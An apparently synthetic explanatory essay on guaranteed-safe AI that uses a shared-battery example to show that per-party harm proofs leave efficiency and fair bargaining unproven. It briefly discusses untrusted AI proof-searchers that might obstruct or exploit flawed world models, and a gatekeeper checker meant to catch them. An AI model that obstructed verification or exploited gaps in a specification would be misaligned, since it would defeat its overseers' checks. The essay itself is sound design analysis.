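# Efficiency Certificates and Per-Party Safety Proofs in Guaranteed-Safe AI

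## What guaranteed-safe AI proves, and for whom

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system is deployed with a mathematical guarantee about its effects, ideally a proof that a simple computer program can check. The guarantee includes a number, such as an upper limit on the chance that the system injures someone, and it holds relative to an explicit model of the environment in which the system will act. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They criticize existing practice because testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

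Many of the systems for which people propose such guarantees, like power grids, supply chains and data centres with many tenants, affect several groups at once. A developer can give each group a proof that the system keeps that group's risk below an agreed limit. These proofs do not show whether the system wastes value the groups could have had, or how it divides the value it produces. An efficiency certificate would show that no permitted way of running the system could make one group better off without making another worse off, and a bargaining certificate would show that the system follows the sharing rule the groups agreed on. Whether guaranteed-safe AI should require either certificate is an open design question.

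### World model, specification, verifier

Three components produce the guarantee. The *world model* describes what may happen next if the AI takes a given action. Formally, it is a function *m* that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because modellers cannot justify exact probabilities for everything, and human behaviour is the main example. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the modeller instead list a class of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then establish the guarantee for every behaviour in the class.

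A world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, but it can leave out everything else. Where it simplifies, it should err towards including too many possibilities. A specification that mentions only harm therefore permits a model that leaves out benefits altogether, and nobody could tell from such a model which of two safe policies does more good.

Mistakes in the model weaken the guarantee by an amount that one can sometimes calculate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification over *n* steps, then the real system meets it with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a minute for a year (525,600 steps) and a model with a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability is only about 59%.

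The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it is a function ψ that assigns a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a robot never strikes a person, to each pair of a policy and a world model. A *policy* (written π) is a rule that picks the system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Engineers routinely write safety specifications for drones and medical devices. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm, and a measurable stand-in for harm may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

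Under the definition, the specification ψ should encode society's own criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation, so the numbers in it are political choices. The specification must also be bounded, because Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy it completely and then have no pressure to optimise further. An instruction to produce as much value as possible does not qualify.

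The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes, estimates or bounds ψ(π, *m*). Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier searches the possible inputs at random and can quantify how much it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and outright proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

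A guaranteed-safe system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, ⟨π, *m*, ψ, V⟩, such that the verifier's result falls within a permissible range. The result does not depend on how the developers produced the policy or which other policies they might have chosen, because the verifier checks only the given policy.

### Why an untrusted AI may search for the proof

Proofs about complicated systems are hard to find. The plan in guaranteed-safe AI is to have powerful AI search for them, including AI that nobody has reason to trust. This plan relies on a fact that computer scientists have used for decades, which is that an answer can be far easier to check than to find if it comes with the right supporting data.

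McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a *certificate*, an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that particular output. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, gives the example of testing whether the points of a network can be painted in two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust that it contains no bug. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also supplies the colouring, and the user checks each line once. If the answer is no, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of points, which proves the answer because colours would have to alternate around the loop, and that is impossible with an odd number of points.

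The user of such a program doesn't need to know how it works, and the program may even be badly written or tampered with. If its certificate passes, the answer is right. Otherwise the user discards it. This guarantee depends on the *trusted checker*, the short program that examines certificates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check formal proofs. Humans need to understand those lines, but not the proof or the system it concerns.

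The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made this the basis of a funding programme. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that combines AI models with separate jobs. Some help scientists write the world model and the specification, and humans review every change. Others search for proofs. A further training process shapes the controller so that proofs about it are easier to find. A formally verified checker then checks the controller's certificate, and the controller goes into operation only if the certificate passes.

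For a machine, one type of certificate on Dalrymple's list is the barrier certificate. It is a function that gives each state of the system a number, which is zero or below for every starting state and above zero for every unsafe one. No step the controller can take moves the system from a state at zero or below to one above zero. If these conditions hold, no run of the system ever reaches an unsafe state, however long it lasts. Finding such a function may take enormous computation, but checking a proposed one only requires confirming the conditions. Dalrymple's list also includes related methods for systems that involve chance, which prove an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

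Failure to find a proof does not show that a system is dangerous, so a weak or obstructive proof-searcher wastes time and leaves good policies unproven. It cannot get a false claim past a correct checker, but it can benefit from a valid proof of the wrong claim. If the world model omits a hazard, the checker will accept a valid proof that ignores it. Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the ARIA thesis, Ammann accordingly expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up, and makes tools for auditing them a separate funding area.

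Ammann's version also reports that ARIA has retreated from its original plan, moving £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools because frontier AI advanced faster than the founding thesis assumed. ARIA also now considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The plan still divides the work between untrusted search and a small checker.

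### One specification in words and symbols

The founding thesis contains a specification short enough to read in full. Dalrymple offers it as an example of what a requirement might look like. Lightly rewritten, it is:

Pr_ω [ ∃ *v* ∈ V : Harmed(*v*, W(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*, W(Nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here V is the set of people the specification covers, and W is the world model. The symbol ω stands for one possible outcome of everything uncertain, including the weather, equipment failures, and people's decisions. For each ω, the world model produces two histories, W(AI, ω) with the AI in control and W(Nothing, ω) with the AI doing nothing. The expression in square brackets is true when at least one person *v* exists (∃) who is harmed in the first history and (∧) is not (¬) harmed in the second. The probability of drawing such an ω must be below one in ten thousand.

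In plain words, the AI must be very unlikely to harm anyone who would have been fine had it done nothing.

The formula compares the histories with and without the AI within a single ω, so it does not attribute to the AI a hospital power outage that a storm would have caused anyway. It also does not count harm prevented. A controller that is certain to save a hundred lives, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing somebody who would otherwise have lived, fails the test. The policy of doing nothing always passes. Replacing "AI" with "Nothing" makes the two histories identical, and since nobody can be both harmed and unharmed in the same history, the probability is exactly zero.

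The protection each person gets depends on where "there exists" appears in the formula. The formula limits the chance that *at least one* person in V is harmed. Each individual's chance of harm is no higher than that, so the single bound protects everyone in V. Separate limits for each person would protect the group less. If a thousand people each face an independent risk of one in a hundred thousand, the chance that at least one is harmed is about 1%, a hundred times the limit in the formula. The proof does not protect people outside V, so whoever defines V decides whom it covers.

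In a revised edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) keeps the bound and adds regret to the quantities a specification language should be able to handle. Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available. A specification based on regret would compare a policy with the available alternatives, whereas the harm formula compares it only with inaction.

### Several parties

Proofs that anyone can check are useful to people who do not trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the main benefits of their approach, because every party can audit the specification and confirm for itself that a proposed system conforms to it. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which states were willing to ratify in large part because each could verify that the others were not diverting their nuclear activities to military purposes. A party here is a person or group whose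 interests the specification is meant to protect. A *constraint proof* for one party shows that a policy keeps that party's harm below a limit, or its benefit above a floor.

The *utility* u_i(π) of party *i*, for *i* from 1 to *n*, is the benefit that party can expect under policy π, measured on its own scale. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it gives every party at least as much utility and at least one party more. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no allowed policy dominates it, so enlarging the set of allowed policies can make an efficient policy inefficient.

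Efficiency usually leaves many policies standing, and the parties will disagree about which to take. A *bargaining rule* picks one. It needs to know what the parties can have together and what each gets if they reach no agreement, which economists call the *disagreement point* and write as d = (d₁, …, d_n). The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Among the allowed policies that leave no party below its disagreement level, choose the one that maximises the product of the gains:

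(u₁(π) − d₁) × (u₂(π) − d₂) × … × (u_n(π) − d_n)

Maximising the product of the gains favours balanced outcomes, since the product falls to zero if any party gains nothing. The result also doesn't depend on the units each party uses. Multiplying one party's utilities by a hundred multiplies the product for every policy by a hundred, so the same policy still wins. If the rule maximised the *sum* of the gains instead, a party could tilt the outcome by restating its benefits on a larger scale. Nash proved that, when the parties may randomise, his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including this independence from units and Pareto optimality. A Nash bargain is therefore always efficient, though most efficient policies are not the Nash bargain.

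### A battery shared by two districts

Dalrymple proposed the minute-to-minute dispatch of electricity as a possible demonstration of these ideas and remarked that energy storage makes it especially complex. Ammann still lists energy dispatch among the possible applications. Suppose two districts, A and B, own a large battery together, and an AI decides when to charge it and whom to supply.

The AI has five basic policies. The table gives the yearly gain to each district over leaving the battery unused, in millions of pounds. It also gives the harm to each district, meaning the probability over a year that somebody there comes to harm who would have been unharmed with the battery unused. The districts have agreed that harm to either must not exceed 0.001. (That is ten times looser than the figure in the ARIA formula, and each district has its own limit where the formula has one limit for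 everybody.)

| Policy | Gain to A | Gain to B | Harm to each district | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Wasteful | 3 | 3 | 0.001 | Yes |
| All-to-A | 12 | 0 | 0.001 | Yes |
| All-to-B | 0 | 6 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Reckless | 20 | 10 | 0.02 | No |

The AI may also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between All-to-A and All-to-B. If each district cares about its expected gain in money, an even mix of those two policies is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, with harm still at 0.001. With A's gain on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the payoffs that the AI can reach safely fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6). Occasionally using Reckless does not enlarge this triangle. The harm limit would allow Reckless one time in twenty if the battery were otherwise idle, and that yields only (1, 0.5), which is well inside the triangle.

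Every efficient outcome lies on the sloping edge from (12, 0) to (0, 6), where each extra million for B costs A two million. Wasteful, at (3, 3), lies below the edge. Moving to the even mix would double A's gain while leaving B's unchanged, and a mix of one-third All-to-A and two-thirds All-to-B would give each district 4. Without randomisation, none of the other safe policies in the table dominates Wasteful, because All-to-A is worse for B, All-to-B is worse for A, and Idle is worse for both. Reckless would dominate it, but Reckless is not allowed.

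If the districts cannot agree how to run the battery, it goes unused, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). On the sloping edge, B's gain is 6 − u_A/2, so Nash's rule maximises u_A × (6 − u_A/2), which peaks at u_A = 6. The Nash bargain is therefore the even mix, (6, 3), with a product of 18. The equal split, (4, 4), has a product of 16, and Wasteful has a product of 9. If district A had a fallback worth 4, the disagreement point would move to (4, 0) and the bargain to (8, 2).

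The safety proofs give each district a certificate that its harm stays within 0.001, and each district can run the checker itself. Under All-to-A, district B's certificate passes even though B bears the full permitted risk and receives nothing in return. Under Wasteful, both certificates pass even though each district forgoes at least a million pounds a year. The proofs exclude Reckless, but a *selector*, which may be a person or a program, picks one of the policies that pass the required checks, and the districts have no proof about how it chose.

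The formal definition allows a stronger requirement than avoiding harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. One of their examples is an AI that allocates computing power among the tenants of a data centre. Its specification includes efficient allocation, but they do not explain how anyone would verify it. A proof that a policy is optimal would take more work than a proof about harm, because it has to cover every alternative the AI was allowed to choose. Four of the five policies in the table pass the current safety check, which raises the question of whether the framework should require proof of anything more.

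## What the Open Agency Architecture and its successors ask for

The designers of guaranteed-safe AI have written about bargaining and Pareto optimality from the start. They ask for bargaining as a way to choose policies, and for proof that harm stays within limits. They do not ask for proof that no permitted policy would have done better, and a system can meet their two requirements while falling well short of the best policy.

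### Choosing a bargain without proving it

This can happen with the shared battery. Suppose the AI's training finds Idle, Wasteful and All-to-A but never All-to-B. A bargaining program then applies Nash's rule to mixtures of the policies it has. The best of these mixtures use Wasteful part of the time and All-to-A the rest, so their payoffs lie on the line from (3, 3) to (12, 0), where B's gain is 4 − u_A/3. The product u_A × (4 − u_A/3) peaks at u_A = 6, so the program chooses (6, 2) by running Wasteful two-thirds of the time and All-to-A one-third.

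The program has made no mistake and both harm proofs pass, but District B loses a million pounds a year because the true Nash bargain is (6, 3). Rerunning the program would return (6, 2) again, so it would not expose the loss. The districts would need a proof that covers policies the training never found.

For an efficiency certificate, such a proof must show that no permitted policy dominates the chosen one. For a bargaining certificate under Nash's rule, it must show that no permitted policy gives a larger product of gains.

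### The Open Agency Architecture

The bargaining program descends directly from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. It outlines a plan for an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which AI could cause a global catastrophe, without creating worse dangers of its own. The plan separates three activities: learning how the world works and what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time.

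Some AI services would help scientists build the world model, and others, which davidad calls elicitors, would help stakeholders express their wishes in the model's formal language. Reinforcement learning would then find policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes. A "bargaining solver" would calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a "Pareto-optimal bargaining solution", using random numbers from a source that anyone can check.

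The battery example illustrates why the solver might need random numbers. If training maximises a weighted sum of the districts' gains, All-to-A scores 12 times A's weight and All-to-B scores 6 times B's. Training therefore produces All-to-A when B's weight is less than double A's, and All-to-B when it is more. At exactly double, the two policies and all their mixtures tie. No weighting makes the even mix the unique best policy, so the solver has to produce it by choosing between the two policies at random with equal probability.

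davidad suggests drand, a public service that publishes random numbers along with the data needed to check them. With such a source, neither district could suspect the operator of fixing the toss. The districts still could not tell whether the odds were right. If a faulty solver had put nine-to-one odds on All-to-A, for an expected result of (10.8, 0.6), the random numbers would pass the same check.

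The stakeholders would then receive reports on the solver's proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They would vote on whether to deploy the policy, with a weighted majority deciding, unless a weighted majority preferred some other procedure. This review could stop a policy that is worse than the status quo. It would probably not stop (6, 2), which is much better than leaving the battery idle, unless someone thought of All-to-B.

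The formal guarantees in the plan come from a model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a modelled system. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, as davidad calls it, is that a formally verified checker could establish high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance, relative to the world model and the safety requirements. The word "Pareto" in the hypothesis describes the benefit to a coalition of adopting the whole strategy and does not affect which policy the solver picks.

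A performance bound is the closest the plan comes to an optimality proof, but a lower bound on one policy's performance doesn't show how well other policies might do. The checker could correctly establish that district B gains at least 2 under the flawed bargain without revealing the missing million. Revealing it would require proving an upper bound on what every other permitted policy could deliver, and davidad's description of the solver includes no such step.

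davidad's plan includes a suitable tool, certified branch-and-bound, which divides a space of possibilities into regions and proves a bound for each, so that it can discard whole regions without examining every point. Mathematicians use this method to prove that a solution is the best one possible, but davidad uses it to search for ways the current policy could go wrong, and he feeds the results back into training.

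### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

The safety of the whole plan depends on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that a short enough list of prohibitions would suffice to keep humanity safe. "Deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden. davidad supposes that there is a set of features of how the future unfolds, each understandable to people and with a value of zero or below, such that humanity very probably avoids existential catastrophe if they all stay near zero. He also supposes that keeping them all at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology that is already scientifically within reach.

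For the battery, one feature might be minus the number of people in district A whom the battery harms during the year. It is zero if the battery harms nobody there. The four safe policies keep it at zero with probability at least 0.999, and Reckless does so with probability 0.98. Zero is the feature's maximum, so it can't separate Wasteful from a mixture that doubles A's income.

davidad expects the right list to fall somewhere between "don't kill everyone" and everything that humanity would endorse after ideal reflection. He is optimistic partly because Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers in the mathematics of AI safety, had made progress in formalising boundaries, such as the one between a person and the outside world. Answering a question under the post, he adds that the formal property should also guarantee some minimum of good things, for example that everyone has resources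 sufficient for at least their previous standard of living. That is a floor for each party. In the battery example a floor at the status quo means a gain of at least zero, and all four safe policies clear it, including All-to-A, which leaves district B exactly where it started.

The constraints are therefore meant to prevent catastrophe, and the bargaining solver chooses among the policies they allow. A time limit reduces the damage from the solver's mistakes. davidad suggests that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades. *A list of core AI safety problems* similarly recommends a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button, so that people can change course periodically, provided that the specification against catastrophe is good enough to keep most of them physically and mentally intact. When the timer ran out, district B could renegotiate a bad bargain,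 though after a twenty-year term it would already have lost £20 million. The timer might not help if the harm limits failed, because there might be nobody left to renegotiate.

davidad presents all this as a stopgap. Asked about the objection that the plan goes around the central problem of alignment, he accepts the description if the central problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He thinks that a more ambitious way of learning human values will be necessary in the long run, "on pain of astronomical waste". So he recognised that constraints would leave value unclaimed, and he put off the remedy.

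In March 2024 he added a note saying that his ARIA thesis had made the post "largely outdated". He stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, although he still regards Safeguarded AI as an example of an open agency architecture. The later documents are therefore better evidence of what the framework now requires, and none of them defines the bargaining solver's role as specifically.

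### Efficiency inside a specification

The 2024 paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI makes harm limits central and leaves out the solver. Its definition does not compare the chosen policy with other policies or cover how the parties should divide the benefits.

The definition would nonetheless allow an efficiency certificate, written as a specification whose value is 1 if no permitted policy dominates the given one and 0 otherwise. A system can satisfy this specification completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require. But that requirement is meant to relieve pressure to optimise, and the specification probably does not do so, because a system can satisfy it only by reaching the frontier of what is possible.

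A graded version has a more practical problem, which is that whoever writes it must already know the highest product of gains available. Suppose the districts score each policy by its product of gains divided by that maximum, which is 18. The even mix scores 1 and Wasteful scores 0.5. If they guessed 36 instead, the even mix would score 0.5 and no permitted policy could fully satisfy the specification. If they guessed 12, as the incomplete search suggested, the flawed bargain at (6, 2) would score a perfect 1. The proof that the maximum is 18 is the bargaining certificate itself, so writing a sound specification of this kind takes as much work as proving that the policy is optimal.

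The paper puts efficiency directly into a specification for several parties only in its data-centre example. That specification requires "efficient allocation according to business agreements", legal compliance (for example, with caps on computing power), and security against break-ins. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI as a model trained for optimal allocation within those constraints.

How much this asks for depends on what "efficient" means. Suppose two tenants of a data centre with 250 servers each have a contract for 100. Giving each tenant 100 honours both contracts, and an ordinary constraint proof for each tenant can show this. But if either tenant could use some of the 50 idle servers without slowing down the other, the allocation is not Pareto-optimal, and only a proof about the alternatives would show whether a better one exists. The phrase "according to business agreements"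 fits the weaker reading, that allocations must honour the contracts, while the training objective fits the stronger reading, that they must be Pareto-optimal. The authors' example is good evidence that they care about efficiency but weak evidence that they would require proof of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car offers a way to keep both kinds of requirement. The car's specification is a rulebook, a set of prioritized rules that may include objective functions as well as probability limits. A backup system maintains a smaller core specification when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. A battery controller could follow the same pattern, with the harm limits in the core and efficiency in the larger rulebook. Failing to prove efficiency would then not put the harm limits in doubt.

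### ARIA's programme

Bargaining returned in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, this time as a research topic. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple warns that any recipe for making AI follow arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that the specifications will not reflect everyone they affect. His answer was a "sociotechnical gate", technical area TA2.4. Its teams would design ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, suggest bargaining solutions to help train certifiable systems with several objectives, and make the final decision on whether to deploy.

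The programme's proofs serve a different part of this process. Dalrymple assigns them to a proof-search area, TA2.2, which is meant to establish an upper bound on the probability that a trained controller violates its specification. The people at the gate would use these bounds to check that expected benefits exceed expected risks. This is a much weaker requirement than efficiency. If the districts value the battery's income above a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of harm, Wasteful, All-to-A and All-to-B all pass.

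The thesis does call for performance, but as something to demonstrate by experiment. The machine-learning teams had to build a controller that performed better in simulation than controllers without certificates, and Dalrymple preferred applications with an existing method to compare against. The districts currently leave the battery idle, and Wasteful beats that by £3 million a year for each district. Beating one or more baselines is useful evidence of progress, but it shows little about how far a controller is from the best available policy.

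Dalrymple's general form for a certified property has the same limitation. In this form, for every θ in a set Θ, if condition A holds at one time, then the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies between l(θ) and u(θ). Here θ ranges over circumstances, and the controller stays fixed. Dalrymple lists branch-and-bound certificates as a useful method for proving bounds on probabilities, but they might well let the programme's tools support optimality proofs too.

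ARIA later moved the social questions from machine learning to the area that builds the programme's shared tools, as TA1.4. It called the work part of the scaffolding that successful applications would need, and expected to fund several academic groups to do it openly. In Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals, the budget was £3.4 million for two to six teams for up to 18 months.

One of the call's five suggested topics is "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and attitudes to risk cannot be reconciled. The first of Dalrymple's two examples is to combine several parties' *reach-avoid specifications* into one score for each possible history of the system. A reach-avoid specification requires a system to reach one set of states while avoiding another. For example, a district might want the battery full by 5 p.m. and never below a fifth of its capacity.

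The rule for combining the districts' probabilities of satisfaction into one score can decide the outcome before anyone negotiates. Suppose one policy always satisfies A's specification and satisfies B's half the time, while a second satisfies each of them 74% of the time. The first policy wins by 0.75 to 0.74 if the score is an average, but the second wins by about 0.55 to 0.50 if it is a product. A verifier could correctly prove either result, but the proof would not show whether the districts had agreed to average or to multiply.

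His other example is to explore the Pareto frontier with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data rather than by experimenting on the live system, and then to find a policy that implements the bargain in a reasonable number of iterations. This comes close to requiring optimality, but it only limits how long the search takes. Each policy a learning algorithm finds shows that some outcome is possible, but not that a better one is impossible. The algorithm that missed All-to-B would have produced a frontier from (3, 3) to (12, 0), and the bargaining step would still have finished quickly.

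The call offers one route by which a bargain might become something to verify. One of the four kinds of useful output Dalrymple lists is mathematical theory that can supply the problem specifications for training safety-verification systems. In principle, a team could have written the Nash bargain into such a specification and left the machine-learning teams to find proofs of it.

Dalrymple's programme funded six teams under TA1.4. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads the project closest to bargaining, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", which draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang at the CISPA research centre in Germany, work on verifying safety without revealing private information, which matters for any proof that depends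 on what the parties want. The other four teams work on law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, and public deliberation about specifications. None of the six teams names proof of optimality as its subject.

ARIA dropped the area that would have used such theories in training and moved the money to verification tools. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple recalled thinking that the programme would more likely than not select no team for the main machine-learning grant. He has since become the programme's Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann directs it.

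In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann still wants quantitative bargaining solutions, including ones that work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete. She places them under "preference elicitation and aggregation", where the aim is to write specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. The parties would thus bargain over the contents of the specification, whereas in the 2022 architecture the solver bargained over policies.

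Ammann expects some controllers to carry certificates for performance as well as for safety and robustness, which could narrow the gap between a bargain and a proof. If the districts wrote floors of 6 for A and 3 for B into the battery's specification, only the even mix's payoffs would satisfy it, and an ordinary constraint proof would enforce the Nash bargain. Somebody would still have to find the right floors. Floors of 6 and 2 would also allow the flawed bargain. Floors of 7 and 3 are impossible, because B can have at most 2.5 when A has 7. The AI would search for a proof without success, and the districts would not know whether the search or the floors were at fault.

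The question currently has little practical urgency because the programme has turned to cybersecurity. One goal on Ammann's list is to prove that a cryptographic library is correct, and all honest users of such a library want the same thing. Users' interests do conflict in some of the later applications she has in mind, such as transport planning and supply chains.

| Source | Choose by bargaining? | Prove limits on harm? | Prove the choice optimal? |
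|---|---|---|---|
| davidad, 2022 architecture | Yes: a solver picks a Pareto-optimal bargain | Yes: a model checker bounds performance and safety | No |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 definition | No rule given; deliberation sets the acceptable risk | Yes: the definition requires it | Allowed but not required; one example mentions efficient allocation |
| Dalrymple, founding thesis | Yes, as an aid to training | Yes: an upper limit on the probability of a violation | No: expected benefits must exceed risks |
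| Dalrymple, October 2024 call | Yes, as a research topic | Left to other parts of the programme | No: the search should finish in reasonable time |
| Ammann, May 2026 thesis | Yes, to combine preferences into specifications | Yes | No, though certificates may cover performance |

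## What per-party constraint proofs establish

Each proof that the framework requires is about a single policy. Let π be that policy, and let M be the set of world models that the modellers consider possible. Write H_i(π, *m*) for the probability that party *i* comes to harm if the system follows π in a world that behaves as model *m* describes, and h_i for the limit on that probability. A harm proof for party *i* establishes that:

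for every *m* in M, H_i(π, *m*) ≤ h_i

A benefit proof has the same form, with a floor f_i under the party's utility instead of a limit on its harm:

for every *m* in M, u_i(π, *m*) ≥ f_i

A proof holds for every *m* in M, while a test covers only the cases someone tries. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple asks for a bound that covers an infinite family of possible starting conditions. For the battery, M might include any level of demand on a winter evening and any way residents might respond to a price change, so a harm proof would hold even on the worst evening in M.

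Floors must also hold in the worst case, so they tend to be lower than what the parties expect. Suppose the gains from every policy could be up to 20% lower than the table's figures. The even mix of All-to-A and All-to-B might well still bring the districts £6 million and £3 million a year, but a proof could guarantee them at most £4.8 million and £2.4 million. If the table's figures are exact, a proof could guarantee the full £6 million and £3 million.

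Neither formula includes any other policy. District B's harm proof for Wasteful therefore remains valid if someone discovers All-to-B, if district A's preferences change, or if a different operator takes over the selection. Leaving out other policies makes constraint proofs durable but also prevents them from revealing waste.

District B can run the checker on its own proof without knowing A's limit or whether A has a proof. It still has to read the formula to check that it states the agreed limit, and to look for hazards that M leaves out. It also needs to know that the proof is about the controller running the battery. Ammann counts establishing this among the programme's open problems, because a proof is useful to a regulator or a customer only if they have good reason to believe it concerns the system they are dealing with.

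### Adding the proofs together

If both districts' proofs concern the same policy and the same set of models, both limits hold at once without further proof. Dalrymple and colleagues include this kind of specification in their list of possible forms, as a set of inequalities joined by "and", each limiting the probability that the system reaches certain states. If a third district joins and the current policy meets its limit, only that limit needs a new proof. If the policy breaks the limit, the AI needs a new policy and all three districts need new proofs.

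The combined proofs limit each party's risk separately. The union bound can be used to limit the chance that *anybody* comes to harm. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The sum can be larger because it counts twice any outcome that harms two parties. If each of 50 parties has a proof that its risk is at most 0.001, the chance that at least one comes to harm is at most 0.05. To guarantee a system-wide limit of 0.001 this way, each party's limit would have to be 0.00002.

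The union bound holds however the risks are related, but it can be very loose. If the 50 risks are independent, the chance that at least one party is harmed is about 0.049, close to the bound. If the only risk is a single fault that would harm all 50 parties, the chance is only 0.001.

A loose bound can cost the parties money. Suppose the two districts want a single limit of 0.001 on the chance that anyone in either district comes to harm. Under the union bound, each district gets a limit of 0.0005. Wasteful, All-to-A and All-to-B all carry a risk of 0.001 to each district, so the AI would have to leave the battery idle half the time, and the Nash bargain would fall from (6, 3) to (3, 1.5). But if the only danger is a fire that would harm both districts at once, the even mix satisfies the single limit, and proving that limit directly would save the districts £4.5 million a year.

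The same arithmetic applies over time, so a limit of 0.001 a year allows a risk of up to 0.02 over a twenty-year deployment unless the districts tighten the limit.

Per-party limits also don't distinguish one large disaster from many small accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a study of how developers set risk thresholds for AI, draws on the engineer Chauncey Starr's distinction between individual risk and societal risk, which often conflict. Fifty per-party proofs at 0.001 are consistent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that harms everybody, and also with scattered accidents that harm one party about every twenty years. The expected number of parties harmed per year is 0.05 in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which limits how often accidents of each size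 may happen. A system can have a proof about such a curve, but the curve describes the whole group and can't be derived from the individual parties' proofs.

### What the selector can still choose

The harm proofs for the battery allow any point in the triangle of safe payoffs, so the selector determines both how much the battery earns and who receives the money.

A selector might use this freedom dishonestly. An operator whose managers live in district A could choose All-to-A and still show district B a valid proof of safety. A merely cautious selector can also waste a great deal. A program that deploys the first policy it can prove safe will probably choose something close to Idle, which always passes.

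The programme's design includes a version of this problem. In the revised edition of the founding thesis, Dalrymple wants every high-performance policy to have a backup with stronger safety guarantees but lower performance. The system switches to the backup when it cannot verify that the main policy is safe. Suppose the battery's main policy is the even mix, its backup is Idle, and a slow verifier leaves it in backup mode for 30% of the year. The districts then receive (4.2, 2.1) instead of (6, 3), a combined loss of £2.7 million. The risk to each district falls from 0.001 to 0.0007, so anyone who reads only the harm proofs would see an improvement.

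### Raising the floors

Guaranteeing each district a gain of at least 3 does not rule out Wasteful, which gives each exactly 3. Under Wasteful, A still forgoes the £3 million a year that the even mix would add. The higher floors do exclude Idle, All-to-A and All-to-B, and they shrink the set of safe payoffs to a triangle with corners at (3, 3), (6, 3) and (3, 4.5), which has one-sixteenth of the original area.

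A pair of floors leaves room of 6 − f_A/2 − f_B, which is the most B could receive above its floor while A receives exactly its floor. A could receive at most twice that amount above its floor while B receives exactly its floor. Floors of (3, 3) leave room of 1.5. Floors of (6, 3) leave none, so a proof of them enforces the Nash bargain and rules out waste. However, floors of (10, 1), (8, 2) and (2, 5) also leave none. A checker would also accept a proof for any of these pairs, and nothing in the proof shows which pair the districts should have chosen.

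| Floors (A, B) | Most A can get | Most B can get | Does Wasteful pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| (0, 5) | 2 | 6 | No |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | No |
| (6, 3) | 6 | 3 | No |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2 | No |

Setting a floor already divides the gains, because a floor of 5 for district B leaves A at most 2. If the floors are slightly too high, such as (7, 3), no policy meets them, and showing this requires a certificate about all the permitted policies.

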